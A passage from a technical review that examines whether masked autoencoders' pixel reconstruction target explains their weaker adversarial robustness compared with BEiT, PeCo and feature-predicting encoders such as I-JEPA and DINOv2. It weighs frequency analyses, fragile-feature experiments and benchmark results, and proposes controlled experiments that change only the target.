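The type of budget also affects the spectrum. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) points out that the sign operation in l∞ attacks moves some low-frequency content to higher frequencies. If the gradient is a smooth wave of 10 cycles, its sign is a square wave with 81% of its energy at 10 cycles, 9% at 30 cycles and the rest at higher frequencies. An l∞ attack can therefore add fine detail even when the network responds only to coarse structure.

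Maiya and colleagues argue that the frequencies that attacks use depend mainly on the dataset. They computed the average cosine spectrum of the gradients that PGD follows in ResNet-18 models. The gradients were strongest at high frequencies on CIFAR-10, but at low to middle frequencies on ImageNet and TinyImageNet. In a second experiment, whose results fit this difference, they trained networks on images from which they had randomly removed 90% of the frequencies in the lowest quarter. Accuracy on normal images fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet, so the ImageNet model depended much more on coarse content.

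Low-frequency attacks also work well on ImageNet. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) tested the momentum attack when it could change only certain cosine coefficients. At a budget of 16/255, attacks restricted to low frequencies succeeded more often than those restricted to middle, high or randomly chosen ones. The unrestricted attack was still the strongest against a normally trained network. Low-frequency attacks outperformed it mainly against defended models, which were about as vulnerable to them as undefended models were. The defences had mostly protected against high-frequency perturbations. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) similarly reports that adversarial training leaves models weaker at low frequencies.

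These results contradict Huang's claim less than they seem to, because each group draws the boundary between low and high frequencies in a different place. The wave for cosine coefficient k completes k/2 cycles across the image, so Sharma's mask of 128 × 128 coefficients extends to about 64 cycles. Maiya and colleagues number 64 frequencies, as in the standard cosine transform of an 8×8-pixel block. If their ImageNet images are 224 pixels wide, the half they call low includes waves that complete 84 cycles across the image.

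| Study | Images | Frequencies that count as low, in cycles per image width |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | ImageNet | Up to 28 |
| Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Up to 12 in the examples |
| Sharma and colleagues | ImageNet | Up to about 16, 32, 64 or 128, depending on the mask |
| Maiya and colleagues | ImageNet | Up to 84 or more |

Much of what Sharma and Maiya call low-frequency is therefore medium- or high-frequency by Huang's definition. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so the highest frequency along either axis is 16 cycles per image, and all the fine detail in a CIFAR-10 photograph would be low-frequency by Huang's definition. Results on CIFAR-10 are therefore weak evidence about which frequencies matter in MAE.

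### Attacks on vision transformers

Spectral studies give little reason to expect attacks on vision transformers to be confined to fine detail. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* used DeepFool, an attack that looks for a small change to the image that changes the model's prediction. The perturbations covered almost the entire spectrum for a vision transformer but lay mostly at low frequencies for two convolutional networks. Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, found that transformers rely more than convolutional networks on low frequencies and on phase (the positions of the waves). This reliance can make them more vulnerable to attacks that target chosen frequencies.

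Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, tested which frequencies in a finished perturbation lower accuracy. They applied low-pass filters of increasing width to the attacked and original images, then compared accuracy on the two sets. If accuracy is equal at some width, the frequencies that the filter keeps contribute nothing to the attack.

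With convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy was almost the same on clean and attacked images under the narrowest filters. As the filter widened, accuracy on the attacked images rose to about 40% and then fell to zero, so the attack worked mostly through the middle and high frequencies. With ViT-B/16 and two other transformers, accuracy at low frequencies was already 10 to 20 points lower on attacked images than on clean ones, and the gap grew quickly as the filter let in higher frequencies. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and with four attacks.

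This result weakens Huang's claim for transformers in general, but it comes from small images, and its l∞ attacks used a budget of 8/255, at least eight times Huang's. The size of the budget may matter. *Inference Time Evidences of Adversarial Attacks for Forensic on Transformers* (2023) found a clear shift towards low frequencies in attacked images only at the two largest budgets, about 8/255 and 16/255. But that test measured the frequency balance of the attacked images, which a very small perturbation would hardly change.

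Huang's explanation also gets cause and effect backwards by treating attacks as if they had a fixed spectrum that happens to match MAE's weakness. PGD computes a new perturbation for each model from that model's gradient. If MAE is most sensitive to fine detail, attacks on MAE will contain more fine detail, and if BEiT is most sensitive to coarse structure, attacks on BEiT will contain more of that. In both cases, the attacker makes the best use of the perturbation budget. A fixed spectrum would matter only if the attacker prepared the images on one model and used them against another.

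Huang's measurement of the perturbations doesn't settle the question either. Their average variance was lowest for MAE, at 1.54 × 10⁻⁴, followed by PeCo (1.66), BEiT (1.69), the supervised model (1.77) and MoCo v3 (1.84). The models' accuracies under AutoAttack at 0.5/255 rise in the same order. But variance adds up the energy at all frequencies above zero and doesn't show how that energy is distributed among them. Low variance could also result from fragility, for example if the attack stopped as soon as the label changed.

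Frequency-restricted attacks on Huang's own models would be a better test. If MAE did as well as BEiT when the attacker could change only frequencies below 28 cycles, its extra weakness would be limited to changes in fine detail. If it still did worse, the weakness would be more general. That is plausible, because MAE did worse than the other encoders at every frequency in the noise tests on frozen encoders.

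### Features that predict well but break easily

Another account of adversarial examples doesn't depend on frequency. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that images contain patterns that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can reverse. A classifier trained only for accuracy has no reason to avoid them. For a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if

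𝔼[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

for some positive ρ, and robustly useful if it still predicts the label after the worst permitted change:

𝔼[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

A feature that meets the first condition but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0 is useful and non-robust. Suppose that, in the earlier example of two waves, the 4-cycle coefficient is always 16y and the 64-cycle coefficient is always y. Both predict the label perfectly. When y = 1, an l2 budget of 2 can lower the first coefficient only from 16 to 14, but it can lower the second from 1 to −1, which predicts the wrong class. High-frequency features are often fragile because their coefficients are small, but an equally small difference in overall colour would be just as fragile.

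As evidence, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which only the fragile features match the labels. They start from an unrelated image and change it slightly until a normally trained classifier represents it almost like a chosen image x:

min over x_r of ‖g(x) − g(x_r)‖₂

Here g is the output of the classifier's representation layer, and x_r is the new image. A picture that looks like a ship may then be labelled "cat". New classifiers trained on such pictures still recognised ordinary cats. The same procedure with an adversarially trained classifier produces a set of images with mostly robust features.

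Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether other kinds of training can use these features. They trained MAE, a contrastive model and a diffusion model (which learns to remove noise) on the constructed images, then froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its outputs. The table, based on their published results, gives accuracy on ordinary test images as a percentage of the accuracy the same method reached after training on ordinary images.

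| Training method | Robust features, CIFAR-10 | Fragile features, CIFAR-10 | Robust features, Tiny ImageNet | Fragile features, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 88.0% | 91.4% | 88.0% | 64.5% |
| MAE | 89.6% | 30.7% | 69.1% | 13.4% |
| Contrastive | 79.1% | 43.3% | 77.5% | 7.4% |
| Diffusion | 83.1% | 51.2% | 86.1% | 14.1% |

MAE learned well from the robust features but poorly from the fragile ones. Li and colleagues conclude that the fragile features are shortcuts specific to supervised training rather than real properties of the images.

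A simpler explanation for MAE is that it may have missed the fragile features, even if they are real, because they are too faint to affect its loss much. In CIFAR-10, the perturbations that carried these features had an l2 size of at most 0.5, or about 2.3 brightness levels per colour value. If the pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25 on the 0–1 scale, these perturbations make up about 0.1% of the variance. Predicting them perfectly would barely lower a squared pixel error, and masked prediction can learn only the part that visible patches help to predict.

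MAE may still be fragile, because a network that doesn't learn a supervised model's fragile features can have others of its own. Li and colleagues looked for such features in MAE by optimising small perturbations from which it could reconstruct a clean image. A new MAE trained on the results, starting from random noise, reached 22.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 60.0% for the contrastive model trained on its own fragile features. But these perturbations exploit MAE's reconstruction, while an attack on a classifier exploits its class scores, so the low accuracy is weak evidence about how easily a classifier built on MAE can be fooled.

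Fine-tuning could also introduce the fragile features. Li and colleagues kept the encoder frozen, whereas Huang and colleagues attacked models after 100 epochs of supervised fine-tuning, which can teach an encoder the same shortcuts any supervised model learns. Pretraining would then affect how readily the encoder learns them. Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer well between supervised networks with different architectures but poorly between networks trained by different methods. If perturbations made for an ordinary supervised transformer fooled a fine-tuned MAE much more often than an MAE with a frozen encoder, fine-tuning would be the likely source of the weakness the fine-tuned MAE shares with the supervised model.

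The frozen models' robustness doesn't match Huang's ranking. After training on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, MAE kept 2.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, and the supervised model kept 0.0%. The comparison is weak because the MAE was a very small vision transformer and the supervised model was a ResNet-18. MAE's encoding was also random in this test, which required a different version of AutoAttack and can keep an attack from finding adversarial examples that exist. Li and colleagues didn't test a model trained to predict tokens, and the contrastive and diffusion models also learned poorly from the fragile features, so their results don't show whether a pixel target gives a network more fragile features than a token target does.

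## Is the target the cause, or another difference between the methods?

MAE differs from BEiT and PeCo in much more than its reconstruction target, and any of the other differences could explain part of the gap in robust accuracy. Huang and colleagues kept the network and the length of fine-tuning the same, and state that the three masked methods also shared a pretraining recipe. The recipes can't have been identical, because some of the differences help define the methods. The table below compares the published recipes.

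| | MAE | BEiT | PeCo | Equal in Huang's comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/16 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning length | 100 epochs | 100 epochs | 100 epochs | Yes |
| Pretraining length | 1,600 epochs for the best results | 800 epochs | 800 epochs | Stated as 800 for all, but doubtful for MAE |
| Masking | 75%, random patches | About 40%, in blocks | As in BEiT | No |
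| Placeholders in the encoder | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Decoder | 8 transformer blocks | One linear layer | One linear layer | No |
| Pretraining augmentation | Crops and flips | Crops, flips and colour changes | Presumably as in BEiT | Probably not |
| Training data behind the target | None | 250 million images | ImageNet-1k | No |
| Learning-rate decay across layers | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.65 | Unclear |

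The pretraining length is doubtful, and MAE may have had twice as much pretraining as BEiT and PeCo. Huang and colleagues' MAE has 83.6% clean accuracy, which is what He and colleagues report for ViT-B after 1,600 epochs. In their work on a defence, Huang and colleagues say they took the pretrained MAE from its official repository, and this model's scores without the defence are identical to those in the main comparison. If a network learns fine detail late in pretraining, the extra epochs could themselves have made MAE less robust.

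BEiT and PeCo are the closest to a controlled pair. Dong and colleagues kept BEiT's masking and layer decay, and say they changed only the prediction target. At 0.5/255, PeCo scores 6.2 points higher than BEiT under PGD but 0.6 points lower under AutoAttack. The effect of replacing one codebook with another therefore depends on the attack, and this comparison can't show the effect of replacing pixels with a codebook.

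### Which of the other differences could matter?

Augmentation is a plausible cause. Huang and colleagues attribute MoCo v3's better robustness to its strong augmentation, and the random colour changes in BEiT's pretraining could likewise explain some of its lead over MAE. Kaiming He and colleagues left colour changes out of MAE because adding them lowered ViT-L's fine-tuned accuracy from 84.9% to 84.3%, but did not test the effect on robustness.

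BEiT also benefits indirectly from the 250 million images used to train its tokenizer. When Bao and colleagues retrained the tokenizer on ImageNet-1k alone, clean accuracy fell only from 82.86% to 82.70%. PeCo's tokenizer uses only ImageNet-1k, and PeCo still beats MAE under attack, so additional images can't be the whole explanation. But PeCo's tokenizer learned from the features of a MoCo v3 model, and MoCo v3 is the most robust method in the comparison under AutoAttack, so some of that robustness may have passed to PeCo through its codebook.

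The encoders also receive different inputs during pretraining. BEiT's encoder always processes 196 vectors, of which about 75 are placeholders that never appear after pretraining. MAE's encoder processes only real patches, 49 during pretraining and four times as many during fine-tuning. He and colleagues found that adding placeholders to MAE's encoder lowered ViT-L's accuracy from 84.9% to 84.2% after fine-tuning and from 73.5% to 59.6% with a frozen encoder. The placeholders therefore change what the encoder learns, but their effect on robustness is unknown.

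The effect of one choice can also depend on another. In Bao and colleagues' tests, replacing BEiT's block masking with random masking lowered accuracy by 0.09 points when the target was codebook indices and by 0.54 points when it was pixels. The effects of the differences in the table may therefore not simply add up. For example, a pixel target might make a network fragile only when combined with heavy random masking.

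### Adding a perceptual loss to MAE

The closest that Huang and colleagues came to changing the target alone was to add a second loss to MAE's pixel loss. They gave the original image x and MAE's reconstruction x̂ to a pretrained ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, and compared its features for the hidden region. The supplement by Huang and colleagues defines the loss as

L_perc = Σ_{l ∈ {3, 6, 9, 12}} ‖f_l(x) − f_l(x̂)‖₂²

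L_total = L_pix + λ · L_perc

Here f_l is the normalised output of the ViT-Tiny's block l, and λ is 1. PeCo applies a similar penalty while training the tokenizer, whereas here it applies directly to training the masked autoencoder.

Huang and colleagues tested the resulting model at an l∞ budget of 1/255 on ImageNet-1k and 4/255 on DTD (47 kinds of texture) and CUB200 (bird photographs). The results in the C&W column may not use these budgets.

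| Images | Model | Clean | PGD | Momentum | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | MAE | 83.6 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet-1k | MAE with perceptual loss | 83.9 | 9.3 | 15.1 | 14.6 | 2.3 |
| DTD | MAE | 72.4 | 39.4 | 39.8 | 43.4 | 5.2 |
| DTD | MAE with perceptual loss | 75.9 | 42.6 | 43.1 | 49.4 | 11.2 |
| CUB200 | MAE | 81.8 | 17.8 | 18.1 | 23.4 | 0.2 |
| CUB200 | MAE with perceptual loss | 82.1 | 19.0 | 22.3 | 25.5 | 3.9 |

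Every score improved, including clean accuracy. The new model is still an MAE, with the same kind of encoder and separate decoder, so differences in masking, placeholders or decoder design can't explain the improvement. This supports a role for the target. On ImageNet-1k, the model also does better under AutoAttack than any of the five models in the original comparison, the best of which scored 0.4%.

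That last result is also a problem for the simplest version of the argument, which is that the pixel target makes MAE fragile and codebook indices avoid the problem. If that were right, a partial change of target should bring MAE closer to BEiT, but the model with the perceptual loss, which still predicts pixels, scored 2.3%, while BEiT scored 0.0%. The perceptual loss apparently adds something that BEiT's target lacks.

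The ViT-Tiny's contribution may depend on how it was trained, which the paper doesn't specify. If it learned from ImageNet labels, the perceptual loss gives MAE some information about those labels before fine-tuning. If it learned by a contrastive method, MAE may gain some of the benefits of strong augmentation. Either could improve robustness without changing how much MAE relies on fine detail. Repeating the experiment with ViT-Tiny models trained in different ways, including one trained as an MAE, would show how much the result depends on this second network.

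The baseline may not be a perfect match either. The ordinary MAE apparently came from the official repository, while the version with the perceptual loss needed new pretraining. Another newly pretrained version kept the pixel target but learned from attacked images, and it reached 8.4% under PGD but 0.0% under AutoAttack. On its own, the rise in PGD accuracy from 1.9% to 9.3% is therefore weak evidence about the target's effect. The AutoAttack result is stronger evidence. An ordinary MAE pretrained with the same code and for the same number of epochs would be a better baseline.

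Per-patch normalisation is another possible difference. The ViT-Tiny needs a complete image, but an MAE with a normalised target predicts patches without their original mean and contrast. The researchers must either have restored these or trained the MAE to predict plain pixels, and they don't say which. If they used plain pixels, two parts of the target changed at once.

### Did the perceptual loss reduce reliance on fine detail?

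Huang and colleagues argue in their supplement that the new loss can reduce MAE's dependence on high frequencies, but they report no measurement of this. They could have checked it with the low-pass test they used on the original models.

The formula doesn't guarantee such a reduction. Let e = x̂ − x be the reconstruction error, and let J_l be the matrix that gives the change in each feature of block l when each pixel changes slightly. For small errors, the total loss is approximately

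eᵀ ( I/n + λ · Σ_l J_lᵀJ_l ) e

where n is the number of hidden colour values and I is the identity matrix. The first term is the ordinary pixel loss, with the same weight on every frequency. The second adds weight to errors that the ViT-Tiny's features are sensitive to, and it can never subtract any. MAE therefore still has the same incentive to predict fine detail as before. That detail now makes up a smaller share of the total loss only if the ViT-Tiny responds mostly to coarse content.

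The new loss may well respond to fine detail too, since the similar penalty in PeCo is sensitive to blur. It could therefore reward sharper reconstructions, which contain more high-frequency content. Clean accuracy on DTD, a dataset of texture images, also rose by 3.5 points, which is hard to reconcile with the model using texture less. But texture can be fairly coarse, so this result doesn't show whether the model relies less on high frequencies.

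The intervention is therefore better evidence that the pretraining target affects robustness than that it does so through image frequency. Testing several values of λ would strengthen the evidence for both claims. If robust accuracy rose steadily with λ while the loss of accuracy on low-pass images shrank, the two changes would be more likely to share a cause.

### MAE's last three layers

Fine-tuning could also cause MAE's weakness. Huang and colleagues gave each network a clean image and an attacked copy, then measured how much the patch vectors differed after each layer. They call this measure a signal-to-noise ratio, but in their plot a larger value means a larger change, the opposite of the usual meaning. MAE, BEiT and PeCo had similar values until the last three layers, where MAE's features changed much more than the other two models' did.

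They suggest that fine-tuning alters MAE's last three layers most because knowledge about pixels is further from the class labels than knowledge about codebook indices. They also point out that MAE often uses a larger layer-decay factor in fine-tuning. This factor lowers the learning rate for the earlier blocks, which protects what they learned in pretraining. Usually, the classifier learns at the full rate, and each block's rate is that of the layer above it multiplied by the factor. The table shows the result for a 12-block network.

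| Block | Share of the full rate with a factor of 0.75 (MAE) | Share with a factor of 0.65 (BEiT, PeCo) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (last) | 75% | 65% | 1.2 |
| 10 | 42% | 27% | 1.5 |
| 6 | 13% | 5% | 2.7 |
| 1 (first) | 3.2% | 0.6% | 5.6 |

The learning rates differ most in the first blocks, where the three models react similarly to an attack, and least in the last blocks, where MAE reacts differently from the other two. Layer decay therefore explains this pattern poorly, unless changes in the early blocks affect the features only much later in the network. It could still matter for robustness in general, because faster learning gives MAE's early layers more opportunity to pick up fragile features from the labels. But the supervised model learned all its layers from the labels and is more robust than MAE, so this is less likely to be the main cause.

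The idea that a pixel target leaves the last layers further from the labels also conflicts with measurements of the pretrained networks. Walmer and colleagues classified ImageNet images without fine-tuning, by comparing their class-token features with those of labelled images. Accuracy peaked at 45.2% in MAE's last layer and at 26.8% in BEiT's layer 8. BEiT probably peaks before its last layer because its last layers also act as its decoder. By this measure, BEiT's last layers need to change more than MAE's to be useful for classification.

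Experiments by He and colleagues show that training only the last part of MAE can adapt it to the labels. Training just the last of ViT-L's 24 blocks raised accuracy from 73.5% to 81.0%, and training four to six blocks came close to full fine-tuning. The experiments didn't measure how much each block changes during full fine-tuning. Comparing each block's weights before and after it, in both MAE and BEiT, would test Huang's suggestion directly.

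The large change in MAE's last layers may also be a result of its fragility. These layers produce the class decision, so their features have to change when an attack changes the predicted label. If the attack fools MAE more often or more decisively than BEiT, MAE's last layers will change more on average, whatever the reason for its weakness. To separate cause from effect, one could apply random noise of equal size to both models, or adjust the attacks so that both models fail equally often.

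If the difference in robustness comes from fine-tuning, the target could still be the original cause, because it determines what fine-tuning has to change. The explanation based on image frequency would then be unnecessary.

### Are MAE's perturbations more evenly spread?

The main object in the photograph is easy to recognise in the perturbations that PGD computes for the supervised model and MoCo v3, but hard to make out in those for MAE. Huang and colleagues conclude that MAE is a more "homogeneous" vision learner, meaning that it draws on all parts of the image more equally. They also cite the average variance of the perturbations, which is lowest for MAE, as support.

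If the variance was computed from the perturbation's signed values, it doesn't measure how evenly the perturbation is spread. Suppose one perturbation changes all 100 values in an image by 3, half of them up and half down, and another changes only 24 of the values by 6, again half up and half down. The variances are 9 and 8.64, so the more concentrated perturbation has the lower variance. Measuring the share of the perturbation's energy in each of the 196 patches would be a better test.

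The pictures also show only indirectly which parts of the image matter to a model. An l∞ attack moves every colour value by the same step, however small its gradient, so a region looks faint mainly where the gradient kept changing sign between steps. The size of the gradient in each region would be more informative.

An evenly spread gradient does not seem to explain MAE's weakness. It could make a model easier to attack under an l∞ budget, because the damage from an l∞ attack grows with the sum of the gradient's absolute values, while the damage from an l2 attack grows with the gradient's length. For example, a gradient of 1 at each of 100 input values and a gradient of 2 at each of 25 both have a length of 10, but their sums are 100 and 50, so the more evenly spread gradient is twice as damaging under the l∞ budget and equally damaging under the l2 budget. MAE should then be much closer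 to BEiT under l2 attacks, but the gap is larger there. BEiT's AutoAttack score is 2.8 times MAE's at the l∞ budget of 0.5/255, and 3.3 and 5.2 times MAE's at the two l2 budgets.

Huang and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to compare the class token with individual patch vectors. CKA is high when two sets of features give the same pattern of similarities between images. On a batch of 256 images, the patch vectors of both MAE and BEiT closely resembled the class token, especially in blocks 7 to 9, while those of the supervised model and MoCo v3 varied much more. This homogeneity may distinguish masked pretraining from other methods, but it can't explain why MAE is easier to fool than BEiT, because both models have it.

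### What SimMIM adds

SimMIM predicts pixels, as MAE does, but with an architecture like BEiT's, so it can help separate the effect of the pixel target from that of MAE's architecture. Xie and colleagues, who developed SimMIM, report 83.8% clean accuracy for ViT-B, close to that of MAE and BEiT.

In the noise tests by Park and colleagues, SimMIM was more sensitive to high frequencies than MoCo v3, even after fine-tuning. SimMIM predicts pixels but lacks MAE's separate decoder and an encoder that processes only visible patches, so neither feature is necessary for this sensitivity. But MoCo v3 is a contrastive model that doesn't use masking, so the difference could come from masking rather than the pixel target. The PGD result for SimMIM described earlier can't distinguish these explanations, because it comes from a convolutional network with no token-trained counterpart.

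An easy next step would be to attack a SimMIM ViT-B alongside BEiT after identical fine-tuning. If SimMIM proved as fragile as MAE, then MAE's separate decoder and the lack of mask placeholders in its encoder input would be unlikely causes of its weakness. The pixel target alone would not explain that weakness if SimMIM proved as robust as BEiT. Either result would leave some doubt, because SimMIM and BEiT also mask images differently.

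### An experiment that changes only the target

A conclusive experiment would train the same network on pixels and on codebook indices, with everything else unchanged, and do so in both MAE's and BEiT's set-ups. Researchers have already trained all four models, but published only their clean accuracy:

| Set-up | Pixel target | Codebook indices |
|---|---|---|
| MAE, ViT-B, from He and colleagues | 83.6% | 83.6% |
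| BEiT, ViT-B, from Bao and colleagues | 81.0% | 82.9% |

The BEiT models were pretrained for 300 epochs, so comparisons are safest within a row. The MAE row is particularly useful because its two models have equal clean accuracy and the indices come from the same tokenizer that BEiT uses. Predicting indices requires changing only the decoder's final layer, from 768 outputs per patch to 8,192.

If the models trained on indices were more robust in both rows, the target would be the cause. If the two models in each row were about equally robust and only the rows differed, the cause would be the masking, the architecture or the augmentation. If there were a gap only in the MAE row, a pixel target would reduce robustness only in combination with something else in MAE's design.

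All four models would need the same fine-tuning, including the same augmentation and layer-wise learning-rate decay. Because a given decay factor might suit one target better than another, the researchers should fine-tune each model at both 0.65 and 0.75. They should also choose all settings by clean accuracy before running any attack.

AutoAttack at 1/255 would not be useful for the comparison, since it leaves both MAE and BEiT at 0.0% accuracy. Smaller budgets, or a search for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify each image, would show differences more clearly. With all 50,000 validation images, the sampling error on a gap like the one between MAE and BEiT at 0.5/255 would be about 0.1 points. But chance differences between training runs could be much larger, so each model would need several runs, ideally with pretraining repeated too.

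Training further models on pixel targets with progressively less fine detail could test the role of image frequency. Xie and colleagues have already trained SimMIM on 192-pixel images using smaller versions of the image as targets, and targets between 12 and 96 pixels wide gave about the same clean accuracy as the full-sized one. A target 48 pixels wide can represent at most 24 cycles per image width, which is Huang's boundary between low and medium frequencies for an image of that size. If Huang's explanation is right, models trained with targets of 48 pixels or fewer should be more robust than those trained with full-sized targets, and should also lose less accuracy when a low-pass filter removes fine detail from the test images. If robustness improved but the low-pass results stayed the same, the target would matter for some reason other than frequency.

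## Does the finding hold for newer targets, frozen encoders and other tasks?

Many encoders newer than BEiT and PeCo predict learned features of the hidden patches. Published attack results don't support the idea that these encoders withstand attacks better than MAE does, although theory gives a partial reason to expect it. They should do better if a more meaningful target makes a network more robust.

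### How the newer methods build their targets

I-JEPA, from 2023, predicts features and nothing else. Its encoder processes one large block of the image, and a smaller transformer, the predictor, uses the result to predict several other blocks. The targets come from a second copy of the encoder, which receives the whole image and whose weights slowly follow those of the first. The loss is

L = (1/|M|) · Σ_{i∈M} ‖ŷ_i − f̄(x)_i‖²

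where f̄(x)_i is the copy's feature vector for hidden patch i. A network that gave every patch the same vector would reduce this loss to zero and learn nothing. In practice, updating the copy slowly and passing no gradient through it keeps training away from that solution.

DINOv2 is only partly a masked prediction method. According to *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025), it combines iBOT's masked prediction with the loss from DINO, an older method in which a student network matches a teacher's output for another view of the same image. DINOv3 (2025) keeps both losses and trains a much larger model.

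EVA and BEiT v2 take their targets from CLIP, an encoder trained on images paired with text. EVA predicts CLIP's feature vector for each hidden patch. BEiT v2 predicts codebook indices, as BEiT does, but its tokenizer learned to reconstruct CLIP's features instead of pixels. BEiT v2 is therefore similar to PeCo, whose tokenizer learned partly from MoCo v3's features.

### Why predicting features might filter out noise

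A pixel target contains every detail of a patch, whereas I-JEPA's target loses any detail that the encoder drops. *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features* (Littwin et al., 2024) analyses the consequences for networks with only linear layers.

Take a single feature with value x in the visible part of the image and y in the hidden part. The slope of the best linear prediction of y from x is

ρ = 𝔼[xy] / 𝔼[x²]

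Noise in x lowers ρ. Suppose that the encoder multiplies x by w, and the decoder or predictor multiplies the result by v. Pixel prediction minimises 𝔼(vwx − y)², so training settles at vw = ρ. Feature prediction minimises 𝔼(vwx − wy)² while holding the target wy fixed, so it settles at v = ρ. If the encoder has L layers and all the weights start small and equal, they stay equal, which means that w = v^L. The encoder then multiplies the feature by

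- ρ^(L/(L+1)) with a pixel target
- ρ^L with its own features as the target

For an encoder with three layers, this gives:

| Feature | Pixel target | Feature target |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly clean, ρ = 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Noisy, ρ = 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.008 |
| Ratio | 2.8 | 64 |

Both encoders favour the cleaner feature, but the one trained on the feature target favours it much more strongly. The calculation assumes linear layers, equal starting weights and features that don't mix, so that each feature in the visible part helps to predict only its counterpart in the hidden part.

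The theory is hard to apply to adversarial robustness mainly because ρ doesn't depend on a feature's strength. Halving both x and y leaves ρ unchanged, so a faint weave that continues regularly from one patch to the next can have a ρ close to 1, and a feature target would preserve it. The theory therefore predicts less attention to noisy detail, but a small perturbation exploits faint detail, which may be perfectly predictable.

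*Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel et al., 2025) also studies linear models, on data that mix useful and irrelevant features. Feature prediction and reconstruction both work only if the altered views of each image disturb the irrelevant features enough. When those features are strong, feature prediction needs less disturbance than reconstruction. The fine detail that Huang and colleagues blame is usually weak in photographs compared with the coarse structure, so feature prediction may have only a small advantage there. Neither theory includes adversarial attacks.

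### DINOv2 under attack

Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, froze DINO and DINOv2 encoders and trained a linear layer on top for each task. They then ran 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, aimed either at the encoder's features or at the output of the task. The feature attack pushes the image's feature vectors as far as possible from their original values and needs no knowledge of the task. These are the results for DINOv2's ViT-B:

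| Task and images | Clean | Attack on the features | Attack on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 98% | 4% | 0% |
| Classification accuracy, STL-10 | 99% | 20% | 0% |
| Segmentation score, PASCAL VOC | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Segmentation score, Cityscapes | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Depth error, NYU Depth | 0.46 | 1.29 | 2.74 |

The segmentation score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, with 1 for a perfect match. On STL-10, accuracy was 20% under the feature attack but 0% under ordinary PGD, so testing with feature attacks alone can overstate robustness. DINOv2 does not clearly improve on DINO. It estimates depth more accurately on clean images, where DINO's error is 0.61, but less accurately under the task attack, where DINO's error is 1.79.

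ImageNet results are similar. In *Robustness Tokens* (2024), Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy measured 83.4% clean accuracy for DINOv2's ViT-B, but 0.0% under PGD and 0.9% under AutoAttack. DINO itself did no better in the first study of attacks on it, *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO* (2022), which Pulfer and colleagues cite as evidence that DINO's training gives no more protection than supervised training.

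These budgets are 16 times Huang's smaller budget, and Huang's MAE and BEiT both had 0.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at only 1/255. The results therefore show that feature prediction doesn't make DINOv2 secure, but they can't show whether it is more or less robust than MAE.

Pulfer and colleagues' results bear on the role of image frequency. They tested a small frozen DINOv2 on PASCAL VOC with ordinary image damage as well as attacks. Classification accuracy was 96.3% on clean images and 94.5% after blurring with a 21-pixel kernel, but 0.0% under attack. The model could do without most fine detail on this task and was still very easy to fool, so low reliance on fine detail is not enough for robustness, at least against an attack of this size.

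### A direct comparison with MAE

The same study includes MAE among its frozen encoders. The feature attack here minimises the cosine similarity

cos( f(x′) − μ, f(x) − μ )

where x is the original image, x′ the attacked one, and μ the average feature vector over many images. Subtracting μ matters because the vectors may share a large common part. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but after subtracting their mean, (10, 0), they point in opposite directions.

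Pulfer and colleagues scaled the perturbations to a typical change of about 2.5 brightness levels per colour value. On a 224 × 224-pixel image, that is an l2 distance of about 3.9, twice Huang's larger l2 budget. The linear classifiers were trained on ImageNet and tested on Imagenette, a subset with ten easily distinguished classes. One encoder, MSN, learns by matching its representation of a partly masked view to a teacher's representation of another view, without predicting individual patches.

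| Frozen ViT-B | Clean | Feature attack | Classification attack | Share of clean accuracy left after the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 71.5 | 6.2 | 5.9 | 8% |
| MSN | 85.8 | 9.9 | 5.1 | 6% |
| DINOv2 | 90.5 | 0.2 | 4.4 | 0.2% |

MAE has the lowest clean accuracy but keeps the most accuracy under the stronger attack. The gap between MAE and MSN is too small to rank them. DINOv2 clearly does worst, though it also differs from MAE in its patch size and training images, and its smaller models were distilled from a larger one. Still, the comparison does not support the idea that feature targets make models more robust than pixel targets do.

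MAE looked weaker when the attacker prepared the images on another model. A PGD feature attack with larger perturbations, computed on iBOT, left MAE with 49.5% accuracy, MSN with 75.1% and DINOv2 with 85.5%. MAE kept 69% of its clean accuracy, MSN 88% and DINOv2 94%. Huang's argument about the typical spectrum of attacks could apply here, since the perturbation doesn't adapt to MAE. But under an attack designed to transfer between models, MAE and MSN kept nearly the same share of their clean accuracy, 19% and 21%.

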